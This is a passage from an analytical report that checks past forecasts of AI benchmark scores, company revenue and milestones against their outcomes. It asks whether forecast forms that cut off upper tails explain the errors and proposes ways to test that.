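| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these probabilities are the chances of results at least as good as the real ones, and the questions are independent, a calibrated group would get a combined result as surprising as the superforecasters' about 0.8% of the time, and as surprising as the experts' about 13% of the time. The olympiad question asked when AI would win gold, so it could resolve by 2025 only if AI had won. Excluding it to avoid this selection bias raises the figures to 4% and 28%. All four figures are too low if the same advances in language models drove the results, which seems likely. The evidence of miscalibration is moderate for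 the superforecasters and weak for the experts.

No outcome had zero probability, so truncation at a form's limit does not explain these results. Steinhardt's comparison of the distributions for 2024 suggests that the forecasts were centred too low. The AI experts' forecasts held up better than the superforecasters' because their medians were higher, even though the distance from their median to their 95% quantile was shorter. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95% quantile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, a level AI passed a year early. Their quantile was this low because many had not foreseen the June 2022 result or perhaps had not yet heard of it.

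The superforecasters put too little probability on early dates for olympiad gold. A missing upper tail can't explain that error either, because cutting off the late dates would have increased the chance of gold by 2025.

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that direct air capture would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and experts' was 0.60 million. It removed 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Participants therefore overestimated progress in some technologies and underestimated it in others, rather than being reluctant to forecast rapid progress in general.

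Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and the median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals did not beat an algorithm that continued the current trend, partly because many of the variables moved slowly. Short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views about risks by 2100, so forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's near-term questions is not a reason to trim or keep their long tails.

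### The 2025 survey and its intervals

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the best coverage data in this record. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most came from the site's audience, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Participants could add 80% intervals to their predictions.

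| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
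| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Of all 906 intervals, 77.5% contained the outcome, close to the target of 80%, so most of these people's intervals were about wide enough. The evidence is weaker than 906 intervals would suggest, because everyone forecast the same seven outcomes. Fewer than 40% of the people who answered each question gave a usable interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the coverage figure for that question may be based on the older number.

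Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast. A calibrated forecaster would see at least that many 23% of the time, so these medians don't show a general bias towards slow progress. Revenue is the clearest miss. The form gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024, and by December the combined figure was about $6.4 billion. If the median forecaster had applied the same growth factor to that number, the forecast would have been about $22 billion, which closes 40% of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than the median forecaster predicted.

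The survey shows no sign of a cut-off upper tail. For RE-Bench, some participants entered scores above 1.82, the average of the tasks' theoretical maximums, so the form evidently had no limit at that level. The FrontierMath forecasts show how much one piece of news can shift the median. After OpenAI announced its o3 model, the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high.

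Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The difference in their average scores could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Like the 2022 tournament, the survey provides no reason to prefer one group's long-range forecasts over the other's.

### Panel forecasts checked before their dates

The LEAP panel's forecasts look worse, but reviewers have so far checked them only partway through the forecast period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. New problems may be harder, but the question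 is resolved by the best result, so it can't resolve below 33%.

That is a large error for a median, though the scale runs to 100% and so did not exclude a score of 33%. LEAP normally asks for no quantile above 75%, so a result beyond that point can't show how far the forecaster's own tail extends. The median also leaves out the panellists' large disagreements, so a result far from the median expert's forecast may be fairly ordinary under a linear pool of the same panel. Across the questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 51% of the variation in the pooled forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and 49% from uncertainty within each expert's forecast. If "variation" means variance, the pool's standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of a typical expert. If both forecasts are bell curves with the same centre, a result with a 2.3% chance under the expert's forecast has about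 an 8% chance under the pool.

In spring 2026, the panel's median forecast for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on METR's chart on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Naam's figure for the same model is four hours. The institute's figure is below the median, so the forecast had not failed, but more than seven months of the year remained.

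The problem looks the same as in the revenue question. The panel started from 1.5 hours, and applying its expected growth factor to 3.1 hours instead would give about 7. Most of the likely error seems to come from a starting point that was out of date within weeks. Widening the tail would have helped, though less than giving the panel newer data.

Individual forecasters have had the same experience. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with 20%, 50% and 80% quantiles of 15, 24 and 40 hours. A lognormal fitted to these numbers gives only about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. In February, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, she raised her best guess to more than 100 hours (Planned Obsolescence, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, 2026). This suggests that her January tail was much too thin, but the only evidence is her revised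 forecast. There may never be a measurement to check it against, because METR's suite can't measure horizons that long.

Her predictions for mathematics were easier to check. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her low-end prediction was that AI would solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, after every system had failed the hardest one in 2025. In July, several systems got perfect scores. She also predicted that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. That result remained ambiguous, because systems were finding proofs but people doubted that the systems could explain them well enough. Neither prediction was a distribution, so neither provides evidence about a tail.

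### Metaculus on AI questions

Metaculus publishes complete distributions, so it is the best place to look for tail errors. Its analysis covers 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 with numerical or date answers. On the yes-or-no questions, the crowd's mean squared error (the Brier score) was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. That is a modest improvement, but a simulation suggested that a perfectly calibrated crowd would do worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time on these questions. On the numerical and date questions, the crowd's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a flat forecast over the whole range.

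Metaculus also computes its own prediction, which favours forecasters with good records and makes the result more extreme. It did better than the crowd on yes-or-no questions (0.182) but slightly worse on numerical ones (0.103). The gap on numerical questions was larger on the logarithmic score, where higher is better, with 0.969 for the crowd and 0.842 for Metaculus' own prediction. In the discussion under the analysis, one of its authors explained that the crowd had been overconfident on the worst numerical questions, and that making its forecast more extreme had made the overconfidence worse. This is direct evidence that the distributions were too narrow on some AI questions and that a pooling method made them narrower.

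Outcomes on older Metaculus questions can't show whether forecasts were truncated. Those questions all had closed limits, and their wording ruled out any result beyond them, however badly whoever wrote the question had chosen the range. Newer questions may have open limits, and a coverage check on those could compare the probability forecast above each upper limit with how often outcomes landed there. The published averages combine both kinds of question.

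In an earlier tournament, Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks AI progress, collected 2,700 predictions on 100 questions between December 2018 and December 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146, but many of the questions had not yet resolved. Questions that resolve soonest may well be easier, so this score probably overstates the forecasters' accuracy and isn't comparable with the later score of 0.207.

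### Forecasts that were too fast

Public predictions about AI tend to err in the other direction. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of notable claims, found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. Its author warns that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. This selection effect among forecasters biases results in the opposite direction from the one among milestones. The review is a convenience sample of specific claims, few of which include a probability distribution.

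*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, and its forecasters have graded their own early predictions. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It estimated that the speedup grew during the year and by late 2025 was about what it had originally believed for early 2025. On this measure, the world was more than half a year behind the scenario. The forecasters say they started from the wrong value because METR had not yet published its first study of how AI affects programmers' speed, and they argue that this error gives the scenario a worse grade than it deserves.

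A scenario describes one path, so progress slower than the scenario is little evidence about the tail of anyone's forecast. The separate forecast for the superhuman coder had a distribution with an upper end beyond 2050, and a one-year delay is well within it. The error was in the opposite direction from LEAP's but had a similar cause.

Changes in long-range dates, which people also cite, can't be used to score a forecast because they aren't outcomes. Metaculus' median date for the first weakly general AI can move later without the earlier forecast having been wrong. For example, A's median is five years. If five years pass without the milestone, the early half of A's forecast is ruled out and the median moves to 7.5 years from the start, although A's forecaster has not changed any opinion. Over a longer period, according to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus' dates for general AI have moved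 in the other direction, from about 50 years away to about five.

### Does any of this show truncation?

| Forecasts | Form of the forecast | Outcome outside the permitted range? | Likeliest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2022 | Full distributions, with limited width on some questions | No | Centre too low on MATH; forced narrowness may have contributed on MMLU |
| Tournament of 2022 | Distributions for benchmark scores and dates | No | Centre too low, especially among superforecasters |
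| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Single values, with optional 80% intervals | No sign of it | Centre too low on revenue and Cybench; widths about right overall |
| LEAP | Three quantiles | No | Centre too low, partly from old starting figures |
| Metaculus | Full distributions | Impossible on older questions | Too narrow on some questions |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Three quantiles | Not resolved | Probably too low and too narrow |
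| *AI 2027* | One path, with a separate distribution for one milestone | Not applicable | Starting value too high |

None of these studies isolates truncation, because that would require an outcome to land where a form had forced the probability to zero, and none did. Hypermind comes closest, because its form restricted what people could report, and at least one participant objected at the time. But it restricted the width of their distributions, and the forecast made without that restriction was also too low. There is much better evidence that medians for benchmark scores were too low, though it comes from a small number of related questions.

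We can't conclude from this record that truncation is harmless, because almost every resolved question covers a few years, while the late dates that worry the ministry are decades away. Even if every forecaster had cut off their forecast at 50 years, the record would not show it.

Metaculus could use data it already has to test directly how cutting off the upper tail affects a forecast's score. It would take complete forecasts on resolved questions with open limits, cut each one at a fixed quantile, renormalise it, and compare the scores of the two versions. Because the forecasters and the questions stay the same, the difference comes only from the cut. A survey organiser could also randomly give half the respondents a closed limit and the other half an open one, which would also show whether people change their medians when they see a limit.

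Either test needs many questions. If a limit removes 5% of the true probability, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 independent questions will have an outcome beyond it. An organiser would need 59 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such outcome. Questions about benchmark scores and company revenues resolve every year, so an organiser could collect that many within a few years, though questions that share causes would count for less.
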